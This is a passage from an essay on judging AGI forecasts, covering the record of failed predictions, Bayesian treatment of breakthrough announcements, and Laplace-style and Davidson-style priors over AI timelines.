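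The more careful sceptics did better. In 1963 Claude Shannon called simulating networks of neurons an important line of research, but expected nothing spectacular from it "within the next decade or two". His reason was that the brain had some ten billion neurons by his count, and the simulated networks had a few thousand at most. Neural networks took longer than two decades to produce results that most people would call spectacular. Shannon had named a method, a period and an obstacle, so readers could tell what would prove him wrong.

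Sceptics can also underestimate progress without claiming that something will never happen. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with good forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that, judging by recent results, its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. These were specific forecasts of measurable scores, so the error is more significant than a badly worded essay. But experts who underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise could still be right that high scores do not carry over to ordinary work, though they could also be wrong about that.

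### Promising discoveries in other fields

People also announce breakthroughs in medicine, where the records are better than in AI. *Translation of Highly Promising Basic Science Research into Clinical Applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis et al., 2003) examined 101 articles from leading basic science journals, published between 1979 and 1983, in which researchers clearly said that their finding had a promising clinical use. About twenty years later, 27 of the findings had led to at least one published randomised trial, and 19 to at least one with a positive result. Only five had led to a treatment licensed for clinical use, and only one of these was in wide use.

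The base rate is therefore 19%, 5% or 1%, depending on what counts as success. It is a better guide to final-step claims than to claims of a breakthrough. Most of the 101 findings were presumably real discoveries about cells or molecules, just as most of the celebrated AI advances gave machines a new ability, but the predictions about where the discoveries would lead mostly failed. The comparison is limited because a drug must be safe in the human body and pass expensive trials, whereas AI companies can put a new method into a product within months.

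AI Impacts studied a different question in its *Discontinuous Progress Investigation*: how often technology makes sudden large jumps. Across nearly forty technological trends, the researchers found ten events that each brought more than a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate. One was the development of the first nuclear weapons, which were thousands of times more powerful for their weight than earlier explosives. The researchers looked for trends in which they suspected a jump, so such events are probably rarer in technology as a whole. Their rarity is a reason to doubt that a single insight will take AI from far below human level to AGI almost at once. But AGI could still be near, because steady progress could also get there within ten years.

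A third comparison is with the "hype cycle", a curve drawn by the consultancy Gartner in which expectations for a new technology rise to a peak, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as people learn to use it. If most technologies followed the curve, the disappointments of past AI booms would be a normal stage on the way to success. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, a 2024 article in *The Economist*, tested the idea and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. Many others become common without any great collapse. A period of disillusionment is therefore weak evidence of what will happen next.

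### "It's always been much harder than we thought"

The case for doubting the next claim that general intelligence is near rests on how earlier claims turned out. In the spring of 2026, LeCun said that human-level AI is "almost certainly much harder than we think", because over seventy years of research "it's always been much harder than we thought" (Brown University, 2026). A stronger argument associated with him is that each generation of AI researchers wrongly believed it had found the key to human-level intelligence, so the researchers who now believe language models are the key are wrong too.

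In February 2025, when he was still at Meta, LeCun said that his team would have systems of "a completely different paradigm", perhaps with some common sense, within three to five years if its plan succeeded, according to AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). His own induction should make him doubt that timetable, and he seems to apply it to himself to some extent. At Brown he said that within five years people might at best be convinced they were on a good path to human intelligence, which is well short of a final-step claim.

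The trouble with the generational argument is that the outcome it relies on was guaranteed. Before AGI arrives, different kinds of claim can be scored in only the following ways:

| Claim | Possible scores before AGI arrives |
|---|---|
| "AGI will arrive by year Y" | Wrong, or still open |
| "This is the last insight AGI needs" | Wrong, or still open |
| "AI will never do X" | Wrong, or still open |
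| "AGI will not arrive by year Y" | Right, or still open |

Someone looking back from 2026 will find only failed or unsettled final-step claims, whether AGI comes in 2027 or in 2126. Given that AGI has not arrived by now, the probability of finding no success is 1 in both cases. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the lack of a success should not change anyone's estimate. The same applies to sceptics who say "never", because their record before AGI can also contain only failures and open cases.

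People reason in the same way about old problems in mathematics. Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their model of a problem that needs insight, and suggested that its age made it unlikely to be close to being solved. That is a sensible guess for any single year, but it doesn't help predict when the problem will be solved. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his Last Theorem, a claim about whole numbers, in about 1637. Someone who predicted every year that no proof would come that year would have been right until 1994, when Andrew Wiles completed one. The argument from the problem's age was as strong as it had ever been in 1990, four years before the proof.

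A defender of LeCun could point out that seventy years without AGI are evidence against its arriving soon, but they are evidence mainly because of the length of the wait. Davidson's model already accounts for this by slowly lowering the estimated chance of success in the next year as the wait grows longer. Lowering the estimate again because people made hopeful claims during those years would count the same failure twice.

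The failed claims limit how often claims of this kind are true. As an invented example, if there are twenty waves of final-step claims before AGI arrives and only the last is correct, then 5% of the waves were right. A person who hears such a claim and knows nothing else should give it a low probability.

The record also shows how readily people make these claims when AGI is far away. We now know that every claim made before late 2016 came more than ten years before AGI, and there were many of them. Suppose prominent researchers make a final-step claim in half of all decades in which AGI is far (another invented figure). A decade with such a claim then favours "near" over "far" by at most 2 to 1, and by less if researchers might not make one when AGI is near. An announcement alone is therefore weak evidence that AGI is close. It would be evidence against it only if researchers made such claims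 less often when AGI is near, and it's hard to see why they would.

So LeCun's premise justifies ignoring a confident tone and asking for other evidence. It doesn't establish the conclusion he is known for, that language models will not lead to AGI. For that he needs an argument about language models in particular. He has offered several, and they have to be judged separately from the record of earlier predictions, such as those of the 1950s.

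### Which past cases to count

How low the starting probability should be depends on which past claims we group the new one with. The widest reference class is every prominent claim that human-level AI was in sight. Suppose there have been 40 such claims, all false (the number is again invented). Laplace's rule, a standard correction for short records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives the next claim a 1 in 42 chance of being true, or about 2%.

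But many of those 40 people were excited about the same thing. Ten researchers who trusted heuristic search all made the same mistake, so it seems fairer to count paradigms than people. On one reasonable count, there were four before today's language models: heuristic search, expert systems, machine learning with hand-prepared data, and deep learning for single tasks. Applied to the same history, the same rule then gives 1 in 6, or about 17%, which is seven times higher than the result from counting people. This estimate rests on only four cases, and a historian who split or merged the paradigms differently would get another number.

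A third possibility is to compare AI with technologies that have improved steadily on some measure for years. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Forecasters who extended that trend did well for decades. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that AI now belongs in this class. He cites estimates by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the length of the tasks AI can complete was doubling about every three months, where length is the time a task takes a human expert. He also cites the AI companies' fast-growing revenue. Schubert writes that a cautious person could dismiss forecasts of human-level AI as speculation ten years ago, but that sceptics now have to explain why the trends should break.

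One reader of Schubert's essay replied that a trend is worth extending only if one knows what causes it, since nobody expects razors to keep gaining blades forever. That is true, but it applies equally to extending the trend of failed predictions. Schubert also admits that METR's tasks are unusually well-defined, so progress on them may not measure progress toward general intelligence. The long improvement of chess programs, for example, helped people predict the future of computer chess but gave them no information about general intelligence.

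Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress by "grind" from progress by "insight". People are fairly good at predicting how long it takes to finish work they already understand, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Choosing a reference class for AGI therefore requires a judgment about what is still missing. If AGI needs only more computing power, data and engineering, Moore's law is a sensible comparison. If it needs a new idea, the past paradigms are a better comparison, and perhaps so is the Riemann hypothesis.

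Forecasts based on base rates can differ greatly from those that extend current trends. Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, published a comparison of the main forecasting models in January 2023. Davidson's model, which uses broad base rates and does not account for how far AI has come, gave an 11% chance of AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2050, and a median date after 2100. Ajeya Cotra's model, which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much computing power such a system would need and projects when that will be affordable, gave 47% by 2050 and a median of 2052. Epoch AI suggested that models built on base rates leave room for several unforeseen breakthroughs, while models like Cotra's extend trends that researchers already understand. Some of its staff trusted the two kinds of model equally, and others put more weight on the second.

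## When is a breakthrough evidence, and how do repeated announcements add up?

A forecaster who starts with a probability based on the past has to decide how far to move it after each new advance. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and linguist who organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952, thought that people usually move it too far. When they see a computer do badly what it could not do at all a year earlier, they assume that it only needs more time to do it well. He called this mistake the fallacy of the first step. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), he argued that going from not being able to do something to doing it badly is usually much easier than going from doing it badly to doing it correctly.

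Bar-Hillel (1962) had seen this happen in his own field. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, he recalled that by 1952, simply swapping Russian words for English ones already produced scientific text that an expert could usually understand with some effort. Researchers then solved thousands of further problems, such as how to deal with idioms, but by 1962 he thought the field had reached an impasse. To read "slow neutrons and protons" correctly, a translator has to know whether the protons are slow too, and neither a dictionary nor a grammar contains the answer.

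Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who criticised AI in the 1960s, turned this into an objection to the whole field. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) quotes his description of the fallacy, in which researchers assume that all their work since the first programs lies on one continuous path to AI, and so count even trivial improvements as progress. He compared this to climbing a hill, which gives no assurance that climbing further will reach the sky. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared AI researchers' claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is a few metres nearer the moon, but it could never get there by becoming a better climber.

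Seymour Papert thought Dreyfus was too impressed by failures. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) replied mainly to Dreyfus's claim that AI had stagnated after its early successes. Dreyfus had complained, for example, that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block. The experimenters had chosen a slow camera because it made their programs easier to change, and they cut the time by a factor of ten while Dreyfus's paper was in press. Papert wrote that Dreyfus judged each project by how intelligent the resulting machine was, "as if one were to judge workers in aerodynamics by their ability to fly". The Wright brothers' first flight lasted only twelve seconds. It was important partly because they had given up on a naturally stable aircraft and built one that a pilot could control, a design decision that spectators could not see.

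The monkey climbing a tree and the Wright brothers both got a few metres off the ground. They differ in whether improving the same method would take them the rest of the way, and we can't tell that from the size of the step or the praise it received.

Papert also pointed out that Dreyfus in particular should have learned nothing from the failure of very small experiments. Anyone who believes that intelligence is extremely hard to build expects a program written by one person on a 1960s computer to fall short, and so does anyone who thinks that AI is a feasible but large project.

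In terms of the likelihood ratio, Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were claiming that early successes are probable even if general intelligence is far away, while Papert was claiming that early failures are probable even if it is within reach. Both claims can be right, in which case neither the successes nor the failures should much change anyone's estimate of how near general intelligence is.

Forbes reports that Bar-Hillel was going to argue at a conference in October 1967 that a computer's good play over the first six or seven moves of a chess game does not show that it can play the rest. The day before, Papert told the audience that a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel publicly admitted that he seemed to have been wrong, and later went to MIT to play against the program. It made the standard opening moves, each within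 a second or so. On the tenth move he deliberately played a move that no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half to respond and made a terrible mistake.

A strong program and a weak one with a good knowledge of openings would both have played those first moves, so the moves had a likelihood ratio close to 1. The reply to the tenth move was much better evidence because the two programs would probably have answered it differently. The same program's earlier win against Dreyfus, who had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess, was also evidence.

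### A breakthrough year and a quiet year

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AGI is near. They also think the chance of a breakthrough this year is 90% if AGI is near and 60% if it is far, since a field with so much money and talent will probably produce something striking either way. (The numbers here and in all the calculations below are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A breakthrough therefore turns odds of 1 to 9 into odds of 1.5 to 9, which is a probability of about 14%.

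If the year passes without a breakthrough, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.4, so the ratio is 1/4 and the estimate falls to just under 3%.

Before the year begins, the overall chance of a breakthrough is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6, or 63%. The average of the two possible estimates, weighted by how likely each is, comes to 0.63 × 14.3% + 0.37 × 2.7%, which is 10%. It has to come to 10%, because for any hypothesis H and any evidence E

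P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E).

*Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains the principle in its title, that a high chance of weak evidence in one direction must be balanced by a low chance of strong evidence in the other. A person may treat breakthroughs as strong or weak evidence, but anyone who raises their estimate of the chance that general intelligence is near after a breakthrough has to lower it after a year without one.

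How much breakthroughs should change the estimated probability that AGI is near depends mostly on how probable they would be if AGI were far. The table keeps the 10% prior and the 0.9 probability of a breakthrough if AGI is near.

| Chance of a breakthrough if AGI is far | Overall chance of a breakthrough | Estimate after a breakthrough | Estimate after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
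| 60% | 63% | 14% | 3% |
| 30% | 36% | 25% | 2% |
| 10% | 18% | 50% | 1% |

Bar-Hillel's warning fits the first row. The last row is for an advance that would astonish anyone who thought AGI was far.

Bayes' rule also limits how far a breakthrough can raise an estimate. Since P(E | H) cannot exceed 1, the new estimate can be at most P(H)/P(E). If someone was 95% sure that a breakthrough was coming, its arrival can raise their estimate from 10% to at most about 10.5%, however impressive it seems.

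Quiet years are easy to overlook because nobody announces them. Suppose the figures in the second row apply to each of five years, regardless of what happens in the others, and the deadline for AGI stays fixed. Three years bring a breakthrough and two do not, which is about what we would expect if AGI is far. Leaving aside that AGI has not arrived, counting all five years lowers the probability that AGI is near from 10% to about 2%, while counting only the breakthroughs raises it to 27%.

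If AI no longer has quiet years, "there was a breakthrough this year" has a probability close to 1 whether or not AGI is near, so it is hardly evidence. A more exact description of the breakthrough can still be evidence. An advance may come years earlier than expected, or work on tasks its designers did not have in mind, and those details could be much more probable if AGI is near. A forecaster also has to estimate how probable such details are under each hypothesis, preferably before seeing them.

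### Changes of mind that people can see coming

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that when models such as GPT-4 came out, people tried them, were impressed, and became much more worried that AI would cause a catastrophe. That makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so quickly, but if they had, they should have been worried already. His argument was about the risk from AI whose aims conflict with ours, but it applies to any forecast, including forecasts of AGI.

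Well before GPT-6 existed, Carlsmith imagined someone who was 80% sure that it would be "scary smart". This person would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it was and 10% if it was not, so their estimate before the release should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they instead say 10% and then jump to 50% when it is released, they have changed their mind because of something they already thought was likely.

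He also pointed out that, contrary to a common misunderstanding, a good reasoner can sometimes predict which way their estimate will move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in the newspaper, should expect to become surer. Their estimate has a 99% chance of rising by one percentage point and a 1% chance of falling by 99. Only the average change has to be zero. In the breakthrough example, likewise, there is a 63% chance that the forecaster's estimate will rise.

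By the same rule, the chance that an estimate will ever grow to *x* times its present size is at most 1/*x*. Someone who gives a 10% chance that AGI is near should not think they will probably be at 20% later, because their average future estimate would then be above 10%. They should put the chance of ever reaching 50% at no more than one in five. The limit also applies to people who are confident that AGI is near. Someone who is 99% sure of this gives a 1% chance that it is far, and should put the chance of that 1% ever growing to 10% at no more than one in ten.

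Carlsmith suggests that people should usually expect evidence to move them towards what they already think is true. Someone who believes AGI is probably far off would then expect to become more doubtful over the years that it is near, and a steady drift towards thinking it is near would be a reason for concern. But there are exceptions, for which he credits Katja Grace. In one, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles downstream. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill them, so their chance of dying is now 8%. They expect to survive, but they also expect to see no sign, which would raise their chance of dying to 10%.

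Grace's other example is a long car journey planned for three o'clock, with a 10% chance of being cancelled. The probability of an accident that day rises gradually as three o'clock approaches and nobody cancels, then falls during the drive as the remaining distance shrinks.

The breakthrough example is another exception. The forecaster thinks AGI is probably far off but expects their estimate to rise a little, because breakthroughs are likely whether or not AGI is near. A quiet year is less likely, but it would be strong evidence against AGI being near. A sceptic whose estimate rises slightly after each advance may therefore be reasoning well. But if they had given an advance an even chance of happening, it can raise their estimate from 10% to at most 20%, so a jump to 50% would be too large.

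Even then, going back to 10% may be the wrong correction, because the first estimate may have been the mistake. Carlsmith once put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these figures implied that he would be about 92% confident that all would be well if he were faced with such machines. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk. He wrote that new evidence might have justified the change, but that he might also simply have been wrong, in which case it was best to say "oops".

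However, feelings are not always a better guide than the earlier calculation. Carlsmith describes reading about an experiment in which 25 artificial characters lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. Afterward he felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation himself. But a friend had told him months before that such experiments were coming, and he had not doubted it. The experiment was more vivid than his friend's remark but gave him little new information.

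### Five announcements and one cause

Suppose five companies announce advances in the same year, and each announcement is twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is far. Multiplying the five ratios is justified only if the announcements are independent of each other, both when AGI is near and when it is far. In that case, the combined ratio is 2 to the fifth power, or 32. An initial estimate of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, would then rise to odds of 32 to 9, or 78%.

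The multiplication is correct only if the announcements are independent given each hypothesis. This means that if we already knew whether AGI was near or far, learning of the first announcement would not change the probability of the second. Announcements from companies that buy more computing power at the same time, hire from the same universities and read the same papers do not meet this condition.

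In the extreme case, all five advances are due to cheaper computing power, and either all of them happen or none do. Suppose the probability that computing power becomes much cheaper is 0.8 if AGI is near and 0.4 if it is far. The first announcement shows that computing power has become much cheaper, which doubles the odds that AGI is near and raises the estimate from 10% to 18%. The other four add no evidence, so the estimate stays at 18%.

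Real cases are less tidy, so suppose instead that each company has a 90% chance of an advance if computing power becomes cheaper and a 10% chance if it does not, independently of the other companies. The probability of the first announcement is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74, if AGI is near, and 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.42, if it is far. The ratio is about 1.76. For all five announcements together, the same method gives a ratio of almost exactly 2. More announcements could not raise it above 2, because they can at most make us certain of their common cause, cheaper computing power, which is twice as likely if AGI is near as if it is far.

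Repeated results still help show whether an advance is real. For example, three companies' models have achieved near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, and the second and third results make it less likely that the first was a fluke or due to a flaw in one company's software. They add much less evidence about what success at ARC-AGI-3's games implies about general intelligence, because all three results have the same weaknesses on that question.

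One could reasonably argue that the common cause of these advances is the most important thing about them, because a single method that yields results in mathematics, games and programming could be what we should expect on the way to AGI. Suppose such breadth is three times as likely if AGI is near than if it isn't, over and above the factor of 2 for cheaper computing power. The combined ratio is then 6, and the estimate rises from 10% to 40%. But we should count this breadth only once, as a fact about the method, and not again each time the method succeeds in a new subject, unless success in that subject was still in doubt.

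Failures can also have a common cause. A sceptic may count the theorem provers that could not cope with larger problems, the translation programs and the early chess programs as three reasons for pessimism, but to the extent that they all failed because computers were too small, they are one piece of evidence. Papert complained that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from "the puny machines of the first decade of computer technology", without asking whether a machine with a million times the capacity would do better.

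### The boy who cried wolf

So far we have assumed that the advances are real. But people mostly learn of an advance from an announcement, often made by someone who benefits from it. A simple model of an unreliable witness shows how much this matters. A reliable source announces an advance only when there is one. An unreliable source makes an announcement with some fixed probability, say 0.8, whether or not there is an advance. If all sources were unreliable, an announcement would be equally likely with or without an advance, so its likelihood ratio would be 1 and it would provide no evidence.

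Usually we don't know which kind of source we have. If there is a 50% chance that it is reliable, it will announce a real advance with a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9, and a non-existent one with a probability of 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4. The announcement is therefore 2.25 times as likely if the advance is real. In the earlier example, an advance had a probability of 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.6 if it is far. The announcement then has a probability of 0.85 if AGI is near and 0.70 if it is far, so it raises the estimated probability that AGI is near from 10% to about 12%. Knowing that the advance was real would have raised it to about 14%.

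In the fable, a shepherd boy shouts that a wolf is coming when there is none, so the villagers stay at home when one does come. In a numerical version, a wolf comes on one night in ten. An honest boy shouts on 95% of nights with a wolf and mistakenly on 5% of nights without one, while a joker shouts on half of all nights, whether or not there is a wolf. At first the villagers are 90% sure that the boy is honest, so his shout raises their estimate of the chance of a wolf from 10% to about 51%. After one false alarm they are 47% sure that he is honest, and after two they are 8% sure. His next shout raises their estimate of the chance of a wolf from 10% to 11%.

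The villagers are right to discount the boy's shouts, but the shouts are not evidence that there are no wolves. Because he shouts as a joke, the chance of a wolf on a night when he shouts is roughly what it would be if they had never heard of him. To learn more, they need other evidence, such as tracks.

If a company has often exaggerated its results, that is a reason to check its next result, but not a reason to believe that AGI is further away than one would otherwise have thought. Someone who relied on the company's earlier announcements should remove whatever weight they gave them and return to the estimate they had before.

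Distrust should also depend on the source and the kind of claim. The villagers know one boy, but many different people have announced the approach of general intelligence since the 1950s, and Simon's forecasts are little evidence of how honest a laboratory founded fifty years later is. A source may be reliable about one thing and unreliable about another. Jensen Huang had hardware to sell when he declared that AGI had arrived, whereas Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 came from the test's organisers. The bodies that certified the Riemann proof checked it with software that rejects a proof containing an invalid step, so their approval was much more likely if the proof was correct than if it was not.

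### Choosing what to announce

A company can mislead people without announcing anything false if it publicises only its best results. Suppose a striking score on a certain test has a probability of 0.8 if a model is broadly better than its predecessor and 0.2 if it is not. If the company picks the test in advance and reports the result whatever it is, a striking score has a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose the company runs ten independent tests of this kind and publicises only the best score. The chance that at least one score is striking is almost 1 for a broadly better model and 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, for a model that is no better. The likelihood ratio drops to about 1.1, even though the published score is genuine, because the company would very likely have had a striking score to announce either way.

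If it published all ten results, readers could easily tell the two models apart, because they would expect about eight striking scores from the better model and about two from the other.

Bar-Hillel wrote that an American demonstration of machine translation in 1954 proved nothing to the few experts in the field, but made machine translation a matter of national prestige and helped bring the Soviet Union into it. In 1962 he expected both countries to show off again, perhaps by having a computer translate a whole chemistry article, and he warned that few newspaper readers would be able to judge the quality of the translation.

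He used a rough calculation to show that such a demonstration would leave out the readers' time. A good translator might need two hours for a page of Russian science, which a computer could translate in about a minute. If a hundred scientists then read the page, they would spend ten hours in total at six minutes each on the human translation, or twenty hours at twelve minutes each on the computer's. The computer would save the translator about two hours but add ten hours of reading. Twelve minutes was generous to the computer, because one report had estimated that machine translations took four times as long to read as human ones.

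The choice of test matters even when nobody is trying to impress anyone. People who design tests for AI tend to choose tasks that current systems fail, since a test that every system passes is of little use. Scores on a new test therefore have a lot of room to rise, and will probably rise somewhat whether AGI is near or far. Critics skew the evidence the other way when they pick the tasks on which the latest system does worst.

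Papert accused Dreyfus of something similar. Dreyfus had found a pattern of early success followed by stagnation, but most of the programs he discussed came from a single anthology published in 1963, so they would show little progress after that date whether or not there was any.

### Views that no advance could shift

A sceptic can discount an advance by saying that they expected it, that it had the same cause as the last one, that the source is unreliable or that the company chose the test. Someone who can always find one of these reasons may have stopped responding to evidence.

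Papert complained in 1968 that critics of AI could always demand one more thing. If a machine plays chess well, he wrote, they will say that it is not intelligent because someone programmed it. If it learned to play, they will say that it learned under artificial conditions and not by talking to people in English. He also complained that Dreyfus had predicted no "significant developments" in chess programs without saying what would count as significant. When a computing newsletter printed Dreyfus's loss to Greenblatt's program next to his remark that no program could play even amateur chess, Dreyfus replied that he had been describing the programs of the time, not making a prediction. If so, his remark gave no reason to expect the next program to be weak.

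The charge is fair against someone who would count no possible advance as evidence. By the conservation of expected evidence, if a breakthrough would not raise their estimate of the chance that AGI is near, its absence cannot lower it. They therefore cannot cite slow years, disappointing products or unsolved problems as signs that AGI is far, since these are only the absence of advances they have declared irrelevant. Likewise, enthusiasts who explain away every delay cannot count breakthroughs as evidence that AGI is near.

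A person can be unmoved by one advance, or even by ten of the same kind, and still be open to revising their view if they can name other events that would change their mind. They may think that a famous proof is almost as likely if AGI is far as if it is near, but that an AI system running a department of a company for a year without help would be much stronger evidence. For example, they might give that event a probability of 0.4 if AGI is near and only 0.05 if it is far, which is a likelihood ratio of 8. If it happened, their probability that AGI is near would rise from 10% to 47%. If the year passed without it, their probability would fall to a little under 7%.

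Another person may respond to evidence properly and yet hardly seem to move, because their starting estimate is so low. Someone who gives AGI a one in a million chance of being near, and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, should go to about one in 100,000. Any objection should be to their prior, which has an implication they may not like. By Carlsmith's limit, they should think there is no more than a one in 10,000 chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%.

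Papert's classification of barriers to AI helps to examine the basis for such low estimates. He distinguished "Turing Barriers", which no computer of any size can cross, from "Theory Barriers", which exist because researchers do not yet know enough. He also counted a lack of money and a lack of talented people as barriers. Only a Turing Barrier justifies treating every advance as irrelevant. Stager and Martinez, in *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?*, argue that Dreyfus kept mistaking Theory Barriers for Turing Barriers, and they list chess, translation and face recognition among the things computers have since learned to do.

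Bar-Hillel made the same mistake about translation. In 1962 he cautiously judged that the field was unlikely to get out of its impasse "without a radical change in the whole approach". That was a Theory Barrier, and a reader who accepted it would have known to watch for a change of approach. But in the same article he called fully automatic translation "wholly utopian" and speculation about using machines that learn premature at best. The change eventually came from machines that learn. Neither the first step nor the impasse had shown whether machine translation would succeed.

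## Does each breakthrough make it likelier that the next is the last?

Several breakthroughs in a row would mean that few are left if AGI needed a fixed and fairly small number of them, but nobody knows how many it needs. Some forecasters therefore ignore breakthroughs and count only the years of research that have passed without AGI.

### Seventy years without success

The method goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined a person who knows nothing about the universe except that the sun has risen every day so far, and who wants the probability that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace treated each day as a trial with the same unknown probability of success, *p*, and took every value of *p* from 0 to 1 to be equally likely at the start. For AGI, a trial can be a year of research, and *p* the chance that a year produces AGI. For any given *p*, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 −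 *p*)ⁿ, so after *n* failures each value of *p* has a weight proportional to that. The chance of success next year is the weighted average of *p*, with both integrals running from 0 to 1:

∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* / ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = [1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2))] / [1/(*n* + 1)] = 1/(*n* + 2)

Seventy years have passed without AGI since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, so Laplace's rule puts the chance of AGI in the next year at 1/72. The chance of ten more years without it is 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 71/81. That leaves a 12% chance of AGI within ten years.

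Davidson found two faults in this calculation. By the same rule, the people at Dartmouth should have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so quickly. The answer also depends on the length of a trial. With two-year trials, the chance of success in the first decade is 83%, and with one-month trials it is 99%.

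Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, dealt with the second fault. In their example, a region has had no earthquakes for a decade. A seismologist who treats the decade as one trial puts the chance of another quiet decade at 2/3, while a colleague who treats it as ten trials gets 11/21, or 52%. Sevilla and Erdil replaced the trials with events that happen at an unknown rate in continuous time. After *T* years without a success, the chance of none in the next *t* years is then

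1/(1 + *t*/*T*).

For AGI, with *T* = 70 years and *t* = 10 years, the formula gives a 12.5% chance of success. The correction is small because the record is long. Laplace's rule would have given 11% with the 70 years divided into decades, and 12.5% with them divided into months. But Sevilla and Erdil kept Laplace's assumption of one imaginary success, and they warn that their formula is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait and the record is short.

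Davidson's own solution addresses both faults. He kept the constant unknown *p* but replaced Laplace's flat starting distribution with one that the forecaster can adjust through two numbers. One is the first-trial probability, 1/*γ*, which is the chance of success in the first year. The other is the number of "virtual successes", *α*, which determines how slowly failures wear that first guess down. After *n* failures, the chance of success in the next trial is

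1/(*γ* + *n*/*α*).

Laplace's rule is the special case with *γ* = 2 and *α* = 1. With Davidson's preferred first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the chance of AGI in the next year, after 70 failures, is 1/370, and the chance within ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. Both calculations use the same record of failure, so the difference between Laplace's 12% and this 2.6% comes entirely from what the forecaster would have believed in 1956.

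### Choosing the inputs

The number of virtual successes matters less than the first-trial probability. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 a year and a hundred years of failure follow. The estimate then falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, to 1/110 with ten, and to 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought the drop to 1/1,100 was far too large and the drop to 1/110 too small. If the chance really were 1/100 a year, a century of failure would be only mildly surprising, with a probability of about 37%. He settled on between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

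He estimated the first-trial probability from four reference classes, and he called all the resulting arguments fairly weak. The first was 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had eventually reached, in a median time of 75 years. After adjusting for having picked successes, he arrived at about 1/300 a year. The second was technologies that transform work and society, which have been so rare that he put the chance of developing any particular one below 1/130 a year. The third was famous mathematical conjectures, which have had about a 1/170 chance of being settled in any given year, though he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. The fourth was the many transformative technologies that scientists are trying to build at once. If each had a first-trial probability much above 1/100, we should expect more of them to succeed every decade than seems realistic.

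A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success gives a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research and 50% in the first 299 years. Davidson accepted that others could reasonably choose a figure three times higher or lower. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 8.9% with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and 1.5% with 1/1,000.

The start date has less effect when years are weighted by technological progress, because an ancient year saw far less of it than a modern one. The count could arguably begin in 5000 BC, since people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. When Davidson applied the weighting, the whole period before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the estimate for 2036 with a first-trial probability of 1/300 was 3.1%, compared with 4.2% for a count that begins in 1956. Without the weighting, the thousands of years of failure would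 lower the estimate to 0.2%.

A trial can also be defined by the amount of research done instead of by the calendar year. If progress depends on research, a year in which the field grows quickly should count for more than a year in which it does not grow. In one version, Davidson therefore defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total years of work ever done by AI researchers. AI research had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with a long-run average of 4.3% for American research as a whole, so AI went through more trials a year than a typical field. This definition raised the central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

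In another version, a trial was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system. Computing power had grown faster still, and the estimate rose to 15%, partly because of a later start date. Davidson gave half the weight to versions in which the count begins only when developers could afford to run a system as powerful as a human brain for two weeks, long enough to find and fix its faults. On that view, earlier failures hardly matter because nobody had the equipment to succeed.

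His overall estimate of 8% combines the three kinds of trial. He gave less weight to versions that had strongly expected AGI by 2020, and he reserved some probability for AGI being impossible. He also calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, as it has, the estimate would fall to 4.6%, partly because five of the sixteen years would have passed.

None of these versions counts a breakthrough that falls short of AGI as progress. A year in which AI systems learn to prove famous theorems is one failed year, the same as a year in which they learn nothing new, and either would lower an estimate of 1/369 to 1/370. Davidson intended this, but he listed it among the weaknesses of his method. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a summary of his report, mentions the related weakness that the method can overestimate the chance of AGI in the next few years when current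 systems are still far from it.

### How many steps are there?

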